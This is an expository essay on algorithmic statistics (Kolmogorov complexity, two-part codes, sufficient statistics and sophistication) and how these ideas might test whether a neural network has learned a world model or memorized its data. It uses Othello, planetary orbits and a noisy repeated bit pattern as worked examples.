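# Algorithmic Sufficient Statistics as a Test of Whether a Network Has Learned a World Model

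## What separates learning how the world works from memorizing data?

Algorithmic statistics is a branch of information theory that divides a description of data into two parts, one for the regularities in the data and one for the detail that follows no rule. Grünwald and Vitányi (2008), in *Algorithmic Information Theory*, trace it to two talks that the mathematician Andrei Kolmogorov gave in 1974, when it dealt with single strings of bits. Neural networks raise a similar question, because a network that predicts its data well may have learned something about the process that produced the data, or it may only have memorized the data.

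Two networks could predict moves in the board game Othello from the list of moves so far, but do it in different ways. In Othello, players place discs on an 8-by-8 board, and every move must flip at least one of the opponent's discs. One network works out from the list which squares are black, white or empty, and derives the legal moves from that position. The other searches a huge table of past games for ones that began the same way, and predicts whatever came next in them. Both can do well on any game in the table. In *What Does it Mean for a Neural Network to Learn a "World Model"?*, Li, Viégas and Wattenberg (2025) give the example of tic-tac-toe, which is small enough for the table to be complete. A program could look up every next position without error, but they think it unhelpful to say that program has a model of the game.

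The board-tracking network has what researchers call a world model. *When Do Neural Networks Learn World Models?* (2025) points out that the term lacks a precise definition. The survey *World Models* (2026) defines it as an internal predictive model of how an environment changes over time and in response to an agent's actions. Li, Viégas and Wattenberg require only that a network represent the current state of the world in some nontrivial way, whether or not it can simulate actions. A definition between these two works well for prediction tasks: a world model is an internal description of the states and rules that produce the data, and the network uses this description to predict.

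A network can reproduce a training example without having stored it. If the training text contains the question "What is 2<sup>100</sup>?" followed by the 31-digit answer, a network that can multiply will give that answer whether or not it ever saw the example. *How much do language models memorize?* (Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues, 2025) therefore divides the information a network holds about its training data into two parts. Generalization is the information about the process that generated the data, and unintended memorization is any further information about the particular training set. A real network can have plenty of both, so the question is usually how much of each it has.

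### Why prediction error does not settle the matter

Training adjusts a network's weights to lower its loss, a number that falls as the network gives more probability to what actually comes next. Either kind of Othello network can reach low loss on the training data. Image classification provides a clear example. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (2016) reports training standard networks, with the usual settings, on images whose labels had all been replaced with random ones. The networks fitted the random labels perfectly. No rule connected the images to the labels, so the networks could only have stored the labels. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (2026) compares this case with training the same kind of network on the true labels. Training error is low in both cases, and they differ only in the error on new images, which is low for true labels and high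 for random ones.

The standard remedy is therefore to test the network on held-out data, meaning examples kept back from training, which can rule out a table of stored examples. In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) removed a quarter of the Othello game tree from the training games, and their network's top prediction was still an illegal move only 0.02% of the time, which a table of stored games could not explain.

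But passing does not show what the network learned instead of memorizing. In *What Has a Foundation Model Found?*, Vafa, Chang and colleagues (2025) trained a network on simulated planetary orbits. It predicted positions in unseen solar systems almost perfectly, with an R² (the share of variation the predictions explain) above 0.9999. They then trained it further to output the gravitational force on each planet and searched for the formula that best fitted its answers. Five samples of solar systems yielded five different formulas. None was Newton's, and one made the force depend on the cosine of the cosine of a mass. For a reference model given the true masses, positions and velocities, the search found the correct law every time.

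Part of the trouble was the set-up, which split each coordinate into 7,000 bins without any information about which bins were close together. In *From Kepler to Newton*, Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026) fixed this in a simplified version of the task and then varied how many past positions the network could use. With 100 past positions, its internal activations encoded the shape of the orbit's ellipse almost exactly and the force only roughly. With two, the reverse was true. The ellipse-fitting network, which resembles Kepler's account of the planets more than Newton's, had the lower prediction error.

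Calling the ellipse-fitter a memorizer would be unfair, because ellipses are a real regularity of orbits. But anyone who ranked the networks by prediction error to find the one that had learned the force law would have picked the wrong one. Liu and colleagues conclude that prediction is necessary but not sufficient for a world model.

### Bits, entropy and log loss

Another approach is to measure how much information a network holds, and what kind. The unit is the bit, which is the information given by the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers are equally likely. Naming one of eight equally likely squares takes three bits.

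If some outcomes are more common than others, a good code gives them shorter names. Suppose four moves have probabilities 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/8. The codewords 0, 10, 110 and 111 then cost 1.75 bits per move on average, against 2 bits for codewords of equal length. No uniquely decodable code does better here. That minimum is the source's entropy, which Claude Shannon introduced in 1948:

$$H = \sum_x p(x)\,\log_2 \frac{1}{p(x)}$$

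The codewords follow a general rule: a symbol with probability p costs log₂(1/p) bits. The rule turns any predictor into a compressor, through a method called arithmetic coding. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and, for each symbol, keeps a slice as wide as the probability that the predictor gave to that symbol. Three moves with predicted probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 leave a slice 1/64 wide, and it takes about six bits to name a number inside it. A receiver who runs the same predictor can retrace the slices and recover the moves. For a whole sequence the cost is about

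$$L(x) = \sum_i \log_2 \frac{1}{p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1})}$$

This sum is also the log loss that language models are trained to reduce, apart from the base of the logarithm. Lowering the loss is therefore the same task as shortening the compressed file, as *Language Modeling Is Compression* (2023) explains. *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) concludes that, in practice, compression depends almost entirely on the quality of the predictions. Confident mistakes lengthen the file a lot. A move to which the network assigned a probability of 1 in 1,024 takes ten bits to encode.

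The sum leaves out one cost. The receiver needs the predictor too, and somebody has to send it.

### Kolmogorov complexity

Entropy is a property of a source, not of a particular object such as a training set. In *Shannon Information and Kolmogorov Complexity*, Grünwald and Vitányi (2010) show that a source that can send only two messages has an entropy of at most one bit, even if each message is as long and complex as a novel.

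The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) of an individual string x is the length in bits of the shortest program that outputs x and halts. A short loop can print ten thousand 1s, and most of its length is the roughly 14 bits that specify the number 10,000. The digits of π look patternless, but a short program can produce any number of them. For a string of coin flips, there is usually no shorter program than one that contains the whole string and prints it.

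The definition seems to depend on the programming language, but only up to a constant. Grünwald and Vitányi give the argument with LISP and Java. Take the shortest Java program for x and put in front of it a compiler, written in LISP, that translates Java into LISP. The combination is a LISP description of x, so

$$K_{\text{LISP}}(x) \le K_{\text{Java}}(x) + c$$

where c is the length of the compiler and does not depend on x. The same argument runs in the other direction. For a large data set the constant hardly matters. For a string of forty bits it can swamp everything else, so an exact value of K for a short string means little. Nor can any program compute K(x) for every x, although any compressor supplies an upper bound.

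K does not measure how much a network can learn from data, because random strings have the highest K. There are too few short programs to describe most strings. Among all strings of a given length, fewer than one in a thousand has a description more than ten bits shorter than the string itself. A million coin flips therefore almost certainly have a complexity of about a million bits, close to the maximum, even though they contain no structure. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) gives more familiar examples, such as a configuration file full of randomly generated access keys, or a photograph of an animal with its pixels shuffled. Both are hard to compress, and a network can learn almost nothing from either. A low K(x) is no better as a sign of structure, since the string of ten thousand 1s also has a low K(x).

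### The two-part code

The trouble is that K(x) adds together two kinds of information. Grünwald and Vitányi separate them in a record of planetary observations. One part of a short description states the laws of gravity and the settings of the instruments; the other lists the measurement errors. A description of this form is a two-part code. Its model part describes the regularities, and its residual part supplies whatever else a receiver needs to recover the data exactly. If H is a model, L(H) its length in bits and P(x | H) the probability it gives to the data, the best two-part code has length

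$$L(x) = \min_H \left[\, L(H) + \log_2 \frac{1}{P(x \mid H)} \,\right]$$

Splitting the code into a model and a residual part does not have to make it longer. If the model can be any computing machine and the residual part can be any input to it, the shortest two-part code has length K(x), up to a constant.

Nobody can search through all programs for the best H, so Finzi and colleagues search among neural networks. *Understanding LLM Behaviors via Compression* (2025) likewise defines the description length of a text as the bits needed to describe the language model plus the bits needed to encode the text using that model. On this view, training is a search for a two-part code, with the network as the model part and its total log loss on the data as the residual part. This is only approximately true, because ordinary training lowers the log loss without tracking how many bits are needed to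 describe the weights.

That gap explains the result with random labels. CIFAR-10, one of the image sets in that experiment, has 50,000 training pictures in ten classes. Each random label takes log₂ 10, or about 3.3, bits to describe, so all the labels together take about 166,000 bits. When the loss reaches zero, the residual part of the description is gone and those bits must be in the weights, so the whole description is no shorter than before.

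We can compare the two Othello networks using invented but convenient numbers. Suppose there are always eight legal moves, players choose among them at random, and every game lasts 60 moves. Each move then carries three bits of information, and each game carries 180. Suppose also that the training set holds 20 million games and that a program for the rules takes 10,000 bits.

| | Network that knows the rules | Network that stores the games |
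|---|---|---|
| Model part | 10,000 bits | about 3.1 billion bits |
| Residual part | 3.6 billion bits | about 0.5 billion bits |
| Total | about 3.6 billion bits | about 3.6 billion bits |
| Loss per move, training games | 3 bits | about 0.4 bits |
| Loss per move, a new game | 3 bits | about 5.9 bits, once the game leaves the table |

The storing network has a much lower training loss because about 24 bits are enough to pick one game out of 20 million. A new game typically departs from every stored one by the tenth move, and if the network then guesses evenly among the 60 playable squares, it needs almost twice as many bits as it would with the rules. The total description lengths, counting both the model and the data encoded with it, differ by less than one percent. The networks in this example differ in how the bits are divided between those two parts. The useful measure would be the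 size of the minimal sufficient statistic, the simplest model that keeps the total about as short as possible.

A real network's bits are not labeled as model or residual, and we do not know the best division of real data in advance. Can dividing data into these two parts still show whether a network has learned how its world works or has only stored its training data?

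## How does algorithmic statistics split data into structure and noise?

Suppose a 30,000-bit string x repeats the pattern 011 ten thousand times, except that a random process has flipped 1,500 (5%) of the bits. The pattern is obviously structure and the flips noise. Algorithmic statistics aims to make this distinction from x alone.

The amounts are easy to work out. Three bits specify the pattern, 15 specify the length and 11 specify the number of flips, so the regular part takes about 30 bits. A bit that flips with probability 5% has an entropy of about 0.286 bits, which comes to 8,592 bits for the whole string:

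$$30{,}000 \times \left(0.05 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.05} + 0.95 \log_2 \tfrac{1}{0.95}\right) \approx 8{,}592$$

Grünwald and Vitányi explain that the Kolmogorov complexity of data from a simple random source is almost always close to the entropy. K(x) is therefore about 8,622 bits, ignoring a constant that depends on the programming language, unless the flips happen to follow some rule.

### Models as sets of strings

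Kolmogorov wanted a statistics that did not rest on assumptions about probability. Classical methods come with guarantees that hold with high probability, but Vereshchagin and Vitányi point out in *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* that such a guarantee may be of little use for video or sound. The recordings that could actually occur may have almost no probability in total, so a method could succeed with high probability and still fail on all of them.

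The only record of the idea in Kolmogorov's own words is a four-sentence abstract from 1974. The rest comes from people who heard about it at the time. One of them, the information theorist Thomas Cover, remembered spending many hours trying to understand the motivation for it.

In Kolmogorov's proposal, a model of x is a finite set S of strings that contains x. A set can represent the properties that all its members share. For example, the set of all 30,000-bit strings represents one property, their length, while the set that contains only x represents every property of x.

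A set also gives a two-part code. The model part is the shortest program that lists the members of S and halts, and its length is K(S). The residual part is the position of x in that list, which takes log₂|S| bits, where |S| is the number of members. (All logarithms here are to base 2.) For the noisy pattern, four models are worth comparing:

| Model | Model part, K(S) | Residual part, log\|S\| | Total |
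|---|---|---|---|
| All strings of 30,000 bits | about 15 | 30,000 | about 30,000 |
| Strings that differ from the repeated pattern in 1,500 places | about 30 | 8,592 | about 8,622 |
| The same, with the flips in the first half of x stored in the model | about 4,326 | 4,296 | about 8,622 |
| x alone | about 8,622 | 0 | about 8,622 |

### When is a model sufficient?

A program for S followed by the position of x is itself a program for x, so the total can never be shorter than K(x) by more than a constant. A set is an algorithmic sufficient statistic for x if the total comes down to that limit:

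$$K(S) + \log|S| \approx K(x)$$

The sign ≈ allows for a difference of a constant or, in some theorems, a few multiples of the logarithm of the string's length. Strictly, the statistic is the shortest program for S, but the term can also refer to the set. The last three models in the table are sufficient, but the set of all strings misses the equality by about 21,400 bits.

Gács, Tromp and Vitányi, in *Algorithmic Statistics*, showed in 2001 that sufficiency amounts to two conditions. Write K(x, S) for the length of the shortest program that outputs both x and S, and K(x | S) for the length of the shortest program that outputs x when it receives a shortest description of S as input. Then, up to a constant,

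$$K(x) \;\le\; K(x,S) \;=\; K(S) + K(x \mid S) \;\le\; K(S) + \log|S|$$

The left inequality holds because a program that outputs both x and S can discard S. The right one holds because, given S, the position of x in S is always enough to identify x. If the two ends of the chain are equal, both inequalities are equalities.

What the left step loses is K(S | x), the number of bits needed to compute S from a shortest description of x. The loss in the right step has a name of its own, randomness deficiency:

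$$\delta(x \mid S) = \log|S| - K(x \mid S)$$

Adding the two gives the excess length of any two-part code:

$$K(S) + \log|S| - K(x) \;\approx\; K(S \mid x) + \delta(x \mid S)$$

Neither term can be noticeably negative. So S is sufficient exactly when a short program can compute S from x and x is a typical member of S, meaning its deficiency is close to zero.

The set of all strings of x's length can be computed from x by counting its bits. But x is very untypical of that set, because x compresses to 8,622 bits and most strings of that length hardly compress at all. A string with all 1,500 flips in its first half would be untypical even of the pattern set, because a description could use that fact to save more than 1,500 bits. The deficiency would show that the model had missed something. Vereshchagin and Vitányi prove more generally that a typical member of S has every simple property that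 nearly all members of S have.

The test is whether x is typical of a model, not whether the model is true. Vereshchagin and Vitányi give the example of 100,000 fair coin flips that all come up 0. A method that inferred a fair coin from this string would be right about the source but still a bad method, because the string is not typical of a fair coin.

However, typicality alone is too weak a condition. Vereshchagin and Shen (2016), in *Algorithmic statistics*, give an example that carries over to the noisy pattern. Suppose we remove a random member y, other than x, from the set of strings that differ from the repeated pattern in 1,500 places. The string x is as typical of the remaining set as it was before, but a program that lists the set now has to specify y. This takes another 8,592 bits and raises the total to about 17,200. The model now contains a lot of information about y, none of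 which is in x. Requiring S to be computable from x rules out such models.

### Why the simplest sufficient model?

A sufficient statistic can still store noise from x itself. For every string x, the set that contains only x is a sufficient statistic, because its only member is typical and the set is easy to compute from x. The model that stores half of the flips is sufficient for the same reasons. All three sufficient models in the table have the same total length, so total length is not a basis for choosing among them.

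The minimal sufficient statistic is the sufficient statistic with the smallest K(S). For x, it is the set defined by the pattern and the number of flips, which takes about 30 bits to describe. Its model part is the structure in x, and its 8,592-bit residual part is the noise.

Gács and colleagues appeal to Ockham's razor for this choice. A more concrete reason is that one can mechanically produce more complicated sufficient sets from a simple one. If we cut the set into two equal parts and keep the part that contains x, we need one more bit to specify the part and one less bit to locate x within it. Repeating this s times moves s bits from the residual part to the model part and leaves the total almost unchanged. Vereshchagin and Shen note that it is not always possible to move bits the other way and recover a simpler model.

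In the example, if we take the stored flips out of the model, every bit saved in the model part adds one bit to the residual part. Taking out the pattern and the number of flips as well would save about 15 more bits but lengthen the residual part by about 21,400, so we stop before removing them. The bits that describe structure are the ones that shorten the residual part by more than their own length.

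The two Othello networks differ in the same way. Both are roughly sufficient, but only the one that has learned the rules is close to minimal.

### The structure function

Kolmogorov's abstract does not define a single best model. It describes a curve, now called the structure function, that shows how small a set one can find for x within each limit α on the complexity of the set:

$$h_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\, \log|S| \;:\; x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha \,\}$$

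No two-part code can be shorter than K(x), so the curve cannot drop more than a constant below the line K(x) − α, called the sufficiency line. Where the curve touches this line, the set that achieves the minimum is a sufficient statistic. The smallest α at which they touch gives the minimal sufficient statistic.

For the noisy pattern the curve is simple:

$$h_x(\alpha) \approx \begin{cases} 30{,}000 & \text{at } \alpha \approx 15 \\ 8{,}622 - \alpha & \text{for } 30 \le \alpha \le 8{,}622 \end{cases}$$

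On a graph with α on the horizontal axis, the structure function starts near the top left, where the limit is just large enough to state the length of the string. Over the next 15 bits it falls from 30,000 to 8,592, a drop that looks vertical at this scale. It reaches the sufficiency line at about 30 bits, then follows the line down at 45 degrees to zero at 8,622 bits, where the model is x alone. The model that stores half the flips lies halfway along this slope.

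Vereshchagin and Vitányi identify underfitting and overfitting on the same graph. To the left of the point where the curve first meets the line, even the best model misses some of the structure, while to the right every additional bit in the model describes noise. With no limit on α, the smallest set contains only x. They compare this with maximum likelihood, which picks the model that gives the data the highest probability and overfits badly when model complexity is unlimited.

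In the abstract, the curve separates two senses of "random". A string with no short definition is random in a negative sense. It is random in a positive sense only if, from some small α on, its curve falls by about one bit for each added bit of α. The noisy pattern is positively random because its curve falls this way from 30 bits on. For certain strings, the curve stays far above the line almost to the end, so no simple model is sufficient. Leonid Levin proved early results about the possible shapes of the curve but never published them because he did not believe that such strings could exist in the world.

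### Does the smallest set also fit best?

Finding the smallest set within a complexity limit is not obviously the same as finding the set that x fits best. Fit is a matter of randomness deficiency, so the natural curve for it would be

$$\beta_x(\alpha) = \min_S \{\, \delta(x \mid S) \;:\; x \in S,\; K(S) \le \alpha \,\}$$

According to Vereshchagin and Vitányi, the authors of an earlier survey of Kolmogorov's work preferred to present β because they found the purpose of h mysterious. The main theorem of *Kolmogorov's Structure Functions and Model Selection* is that the two curves carry the same information:

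$$\beta_x(\alpha) \approx h_x(\alpha) + \alpha - K(x)$$

The height of the structure function above the sufficiency line is the randomness deficiency of the best model at that level of complexity. Any set that achieves the minimum for h also achieves it for β, up to a logarithmic term. The structure function therefore identifies a best-fitting model at every level of complexity, including levels too low for any model to be sufficient. This holds with certainty for each individual string, whether or not the true source is among the models.

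The excess length of a two-part code has two terms: the deficiency and K(S | x), which measures information in the model that does not come from x, such as the removed string y. Vereshchagin and Shen explain why a best set contains almost none of this information. There were about 2<sup>8,592</sup> possible choices of y, and nearly all of them would have given models of the same size and complexity. In general, if it takes k bits to compute S from x, then x must belong to about 2<sup>k</sup> sets of similar size and complexity. Otherwise one could list those sets and identify S by its number in the list, using fewer than k bits. They prove that whenever x belongs to so many sets, it also belongs to a set of about the same size that takes about k fewer bits to describe. A model with much foreign information is therefore never the best at its level, so the excess in a best model is almost all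 deficiency.

No procedure can approximate the best deficiency by steadily improving estimates, from above or from below. But one can run all short programs in parallel and keep the smallest set found so far that contains x. The theorem implies that this search reaches a nearly best-fitting model in the limit, although nobody can tell when it has done so.

The theorem's error terms are logarithmic in the length of the string, and the logarithm of 30,000 is about 15. Errors of some multiple of 15 bits make a 30-bit model of x indistinguishable from a 60-bit one under the theorem, but either is still easy to distinguish from a model of 4,326 bits.

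### Distributions, predictors and functions as models

A language model gives probabilities rather than a set of strings, but the difference is minor for this theory. If the model is a computable probability distribution P, K(P) replaces K(S) and log 1/P(x) replaces log|S|. For the noisy pattern, P can be the distribution produced by flipping each bit of the repeated pattern independently with probability 5%. The residual part of x is then 8,592 bits, about seven more than log|S| for the corresponding set.

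Giving every member of a set equal probability turns the set into a distribution. A distribution P can be turned into a set by collecting all strings that are at least about as probable as the data string x. There can be only about 1/P(x) such strings, since their probabilities cannot add up to more than 1, so specifying the position of x in the set takes about log 1/P(x) bits. The only extra information needed is the cutoff, which adds a logarithmic term.

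Vereshchagin and Vitányi connect the structure function to log loss. They consider predictors that read x bit by bit and give a probability for the next bit, and show that the lowest total log loss on x for any predictor of complexity at most α is h<sub>x</sub>(α), up to logarithmic terms. A set S that contains x gives such a predictor. At each step, it takes the members of S that match x so far, and its probability of a 1 is the share of them that continue with a 1. The probabilities it gives to the actual bits of x multiply to 1/|S|, so its total loss is log|S|. A predictor that uses only the pattern in x loses about 0.286 bits per position. One that also stores the first half of the flips loses nothing in the first half and about 0.286 bits per position in the second. Storing those flips halves the total loss and lengthens the description by the same number of bits that it removes from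 the loss.

Computable functions are the most general kind of model. The function f is the model part, and the residual part is the shortest input d for which f(d) = x. Its length is written l<sub>x</sub>(f). For the noisy pattern, f could turn a number of about 8,592 bits into a list of flips and apply them to the repeated pattern. The length of the simplest sufficient function is called the sophistication of x:

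$$\text{soph}(x) = \min_f \{\, K(f) \;:\; K(f) + l_x(f) \approx K(x) \,\}$$

Moshe Koppel introduced the term "sophistication". Vitányi, who developed the definition in this form, remarks in *Meaningful Information* that Koppel did so without knowing of the connection to statistics. Vitányi proves that sets, distributions and functions give the same amount of structure up to a logarithmic term, so "sophistication" can refer to the size of the minimal model part in all three cases. It is about 30 bits for the noisy pattern and close to zero for 30,000 coin flips, since a function that returns its input unchanged is already sufficient for the flips. For the Othello games it would be about 10,000 bits, if the rules are the simplest sufficient model.

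The functions must be total, meaning that they give an output for every input. Otherwise, a universal machine, which can run any program, would be an allowed model. Its description has a fixed length, and its input could be the shortest program for x. All the information about x would then be in the residual part, and the sophistication of every string would be about zero.

Sets need a similar safeguard, which is why the program for S must list all the members and halt. If it only had to print the members, with no sign of when the list was complete, the set of all strings with complexity at most K(x) would be a minimal sufficient statistic for x, as Gács and colleagues show. Describing this set takes little more than the number 8,622. But the set contains every string that compresses at least as well as x, so it reveals nothing about the pattern 011. They point out that under this looser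 rule, the only structure a minimal sufficient statistic captures in any string is the value of its Kolmogorov complexity.

### How does this differ from Fisher's sufficiency?

The term "sufficient statistic" is much older than the algorithmic theory. In classical statistics, a statistic is any function of the data, such as the average. In 1922 the statistician Ronald Fisher wrote that it should "summarise the whole of the relevant information supplied by the sample". To make this exact, one first chooses a family of distributions with an unknown parameter θ. A statistic T is sufficient if T(D) contains as much information about θ as the full data D does:

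$$I(\theta; D) = I(\theta; T(D))$$

Here I is mutual information, the average number of bits one quantity gives about another, and the equation must hold for every distribution of θ. For a coin of unknown bias, the number of heads is sufficient. Once we know that number, all sequences with that many heads are equally likely, so the order of the flips gives no further information about the bias.

Fisher's theory also has minimal statistics. For samples from a normal distribution with known spread, the sample mean is sufficient and minimal. The separate means of the even-numbered and odd-numbered samples are together also sufficient, but not minimal, because the difference between them has no bearing on the parameter. In the algorithmic theory, the model that stores half of the flips keeps unnecessary information in much the same way.

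The main difference is that Fisher's sufficiency concerns averages over a family chosen in advance, while algorithmic sufficiency relates one string to one model. Gács and colleagues illustrate this with the string 1010…10. If the family consists of coins with different biases, the number of 1s is sufficient in Fisher's sense for every sequence, including this one. In the algorithmic theory, the matching model is the set of all strings with equally many 0s and 1s. This model is far from sufficient for the string, because specifying the string's position in the set takes almost as many bits as the string has, while a very short program can print it.

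The noisy pattern is a less extreme example. About 19,500 of its 30,000 bits are 1s. For a statistician who assumed independent coin tosses, that count would be a sufficient statistic by Fisher's definition and would give an estimated bias of 65%. But the set of all 30,000-bit strings with that many 1s gives a two-part code of about 28,000 bits, more than three times K(x). The count meets Fisher's criterion even though it leaves out the pattern, because the criterion only concerns information about the bias, and the pattern has nothing to do with the bias.

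Fisher's sufficiency and algorithmic sufficiency nearly always agree on data that come from the chosen family. Gács and colleagues prove that a statistic is sufficient in Fisher's sense if and only if, with high probability, it satisfies a version of algorithmic sufficiency that takes the parameter as given. The noisy pattern would be a rare exception, since a coin with a 65% bias has almost no chance of producing it.

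## Is the split well defined?

The noisy pattern is easy to split because its structure function drops almost vertically to the sufficiency line at 30 bits and then follows that line. For other strings, it is less clear where the model part ends or what it contains. Critics have raised five objections to the idea that the minimal sufficient statistic is the structure in a string.

The competing definitions nearly agree, so they are not the source of the trouble. Antunes, Bauwens and colleagues (2013) report in *Sophistication vs Logical Depth* that even effective complexity, a measure from physics, agrees with the versions based on sets, distributions and functions, up to logarithmic changes in both the tolerance and the result.

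### Instability

A model is sufficient if its two-part code is about as long as K(x), and somebody has to decide how much excess "about" allows. With a tolerance of c bits, the size of the minimal model is

$$\text{soph}_c(x) = \min_{S \ni x} \{\, K(S) \;:\; K(S) + \log|S| \le K(x) + c \,\}$$

The choice of c makes little difference for the noisy pattern. The model part stays at 30 bits or slightly less for any c between a few dozen and about 21,000 bits.

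Vereshchagin (2010), in *Algorithmic Minimal Sufficient Statistics*, constructs strings for which the choice makes an enormous difference. For a number k and a smaller number a, there is a string of length 2k and complexity about k for which the simplest set with 2<sup>j</sup> members has complexity

$$k - \frac{jk}{k+a}$$

Take k = 1,000,000 and a = 1,000. Each bit added to the model then removes 1.001 bits from the residual part, so every bit pays for itself, but only just. The structure function leaves the sufficiency line at such a small angle that no point stands out as the place where it leaves. Up to logarithmic terms, the minimal model has these sizes:

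| Tolerance c | Size of the minimal model |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 900,000 bits |
| 200 bits | 800,000 bits |
| 500 bits | 500,000 bits |
| 900 bits | 100,000 bits |

Most theorems in this field hold only up to an error of logarithmic size, which here means 20 bits or more. A 20-bit error in the tolerance changes the answer by 20,000 bits.

Sophistication can also change suddenly with the tolerance c. Antunes and colleagues prove that for infinitely many strings, raising c by a multiple of log c lowers the sophistication by at least three quarters of the string's length. They conclude that a string's sophistication is a function of c rather than a single number. Vitányi likewise holds that only the whole structure function captures the full statistical properties of the data. For the strings in the proof, the structure function still identifies a best-fitting model at each level of complexity,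 but it does not single out one level as correct.

Luís Antunes and Lance Fortnow proposed a way to get a single number anyway, called coarse sophistication. Instead of fixing the tolerance, one adds it to the size of the model and minimizes the sum:

$$\text{csoph}(x) = \min_c \,[\, \text{soph}_c(x) + c \,] = \min_{S \ni x} [\, 2K(S) + \log|S| \,] - K(x)$$

The factor of 2 means that a regularity enters the model only if it saves at least two bits for each bit needed to describe it. The pattern 011 easily qualifies, so the coarse sophistication of the noisy pattern is still about 30 bits. The regularity in Vereshchagin's string saves only 1.001 bits per bit of description, so the best choice is an almost empty model with an excess of 1,000 bits, and the string's coarse sophistication is about 1,000 bits. Small errors in K(x) cause only small errors in the result. But the factor of 2 is a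 convention, and real regularities that save less than two bits per bit count as noise.

### A minimal model with the wrong content

Even when the size of the minimal model is clear, several models may have that size. Vereshchagin gives a string with two minimal sufficient statistics, only one of which is a cleaned-up version of the data.

The construction uses a fact about the halting problem, the problem of deciding whether a given program ever stops. No program can solve it for all programs, but the answers for all programs up to a given length can be encoded in a small number, as Bédard (2020) explains in *Relativity of Depth and Sophistication*. There are about two million programs of at most 20 bits, so the number of them that halt can be written in 21 bits. Anyone who knows that number can run all the programs in parallel, wait until that many have stopped, and conclude that the others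 never will.

Similarly, a count of about 1,000 bits is enough to list every string whose complexity is below 1,000. It is also enough to find the first 2,000-bit string y that belongs to no set with at most 2<sup>1,000</sup> members and a complexity below 1,000. So y itself has a complexity of about 1,000 bits. Now let x be y followed by 1,000 random bits. Two sets are minimal sufficient statistics for x:

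- A contains every 3,000-bit string that begins with y.
- B contains the same strings and also every 3,000-bit string with a complexity below 1,000.

The additional strings at most double the size of the set, so they add at most one bit to the residual part. They add almost nothing to the model part, because the count that yields y also yields the list of simple strings, although that list has nothing to do with x.

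Vereshchagin makes the complaint precise by treating the models as data and considering their structure functions. Removing 1,000 random bits from x should shift its structure function curve by 1,000 bits without otherwise changing it. Of the two models, only A has a curve of this shape. For example, A belongs to a collection of about 2<sup>1,500</sup> objects that takes only 500 bits to describe, but any collection that contains B and takes far fewer than 1,000 bits to describe has at least about 2<sup>2,000</sup> members.

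The proposed remedy is to accept only strong statistics. A model is strong if it can be computed from x by a short total program, meaning one that halts on every input. "Keep the first 2,000 bits and let the rest vary" is such a program, and it computes A from x. Vereshchagin proves that every strong sufficient statistic has a structure function of the right shape, which excludes B. Any minimal sufficient statistic is also easy to compute from any strong sufficient statistic.

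Banerjee (2026), in *Orbits as Strong Models*, describes this requirement more intuitively. A total program assigns a model to every string, so it in effect sorts all strings into classes, and the model of x is the class containing x. One drawback of the requirement is that some strings, which Banerjee calls strange, have no strong minimal sufficient statistic. Antunes and colleagues add that the requirement can make a string's sophistication much larger, and that such strings can occur with non-negligible probability in some statistical experiments.

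### Halting information

Gács and colleagues showed that for every string, the first bits of a count of halting programs are enough to compute a nearly minimal sufficient statistic. Vereshchagin concludes from later work that if two strings have minimal models of the same complexity, the models contain the same information, up to logarithmic terms, even if the strings are unrelated. For example, an archive of Othello games and a genome might each have a minimal model of 10,000 bits. A short program could then convert one model into the other, and neither would be specifically about Othello or biology.

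*On the equivalence between minimal sufficient statistics, minimal typical models* (Bauwens, 2018) examines how exact this correspondence is. With a tolerance of a constant number of bits, a minimal sufficient statistic solves the halting problem for all programs up to some length that depends on x. It can also contain other information, sometimes as much as a fixed fraction of the length of x. A very slightly looser tolerance removes this other information and leaves a model equivalent to an initial segment of the halting sequence, the infinite list of which programs halt.

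The usual reply is that strings with large models of this kind practically never occur. If a source has a short description, that description is a good model for nearly everything the source produces. Vereshchagin and Shen present a more general result for randomized algorithms. The probability that any such algorithm outputs an n-bit string with no good model of up to α bits is at most about 2<sup>−α</sup> times some power of n. Leonid Levin explains this by arguing that these strings contain a lot of information about the halting problem, which is very unlikely to arise by chance.

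But this reply proves too much. Epstein (2024), in *On Kolmogorov Structure Functions*, points out that a string with little halting information always has a very small minimal model. If we add the postulate, also due to Levin, that strings rich in halting information cannot be found in the physical world, then the minimal model of any real data is nearly empty.

The Othello games show how this can happen. The shortest program for the 20 million games has length K(x), about 3.6 billion bits. Consider the set of everything that programs of that length print within 2 to the power 2<sup>100</sup> steps. The set contains the games, since a program that contains the rules can decode them in far fewer steps. It has at most 2<sup>K(x)</sup> members, so the residual part is no longer than K(x). The model part only has to specify a program length, a time limit and how to run programs, which might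 take a few hundred bits.

This set is therefore sufficient and much simpler than the 10,000-bit rules, so the rules are not the minimal sufficient statistic. The residual part now contains them, along with the players' random choices. Requiring the statistic to be strong does not fix this, because a short total program can ignore its input and print the set.

High sophistication indicates extremely long computation. Logical depth is the time needed to compute a string from a program almost as short as the shortest one. Antunes and colleagues convert this time into bits by taking the length of the shortest program that runs at least that long. They prove that this length agrees with sophistication, up to logarithmic changes in tolerance and value. Finzi and colleagues note that the running time grows faster than any computable function of the sophistication. Many rules do not make a string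 sophisticated if they are quick to apply.

### Dependence on the reference machine

Kolmogorov complexity changes by at most a constant when one switches to a different universal machine. *Two Problems for Sophistication* (Bloem, de Rooij and Adriaans, 2015) argues that sophistication lacks this guarantee. According to the accompanying slides, *The problem of Sophistication*, a sound measure should capture structure, have no upper limit, leave unlimited room for noise, and give the same answer on every universal machine, up to a constant.

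Some older definitions fail because they take the model's length directly from the shortest program, so the length depends on the choice of universal machine. One can build a universal machine that identifies model number i by 2<sup>i</sup> zeros. On that machine, a model that normally takes 400 bits would need more storage than the observable universe has. Measuring a model by its own Kolmogorov complexity fixes this, because changing the machine then changes the model's length by at most a constant.

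Even a constant difference between machines can change which models qualify as sufficient if the tolerance for sufficiency is also a constant. Bloem and colleagues describe machines on which every model except the one containing only x has a penalty larger than the tolerance. On such a machine, only that model qualifies, so all of x counts as structure.

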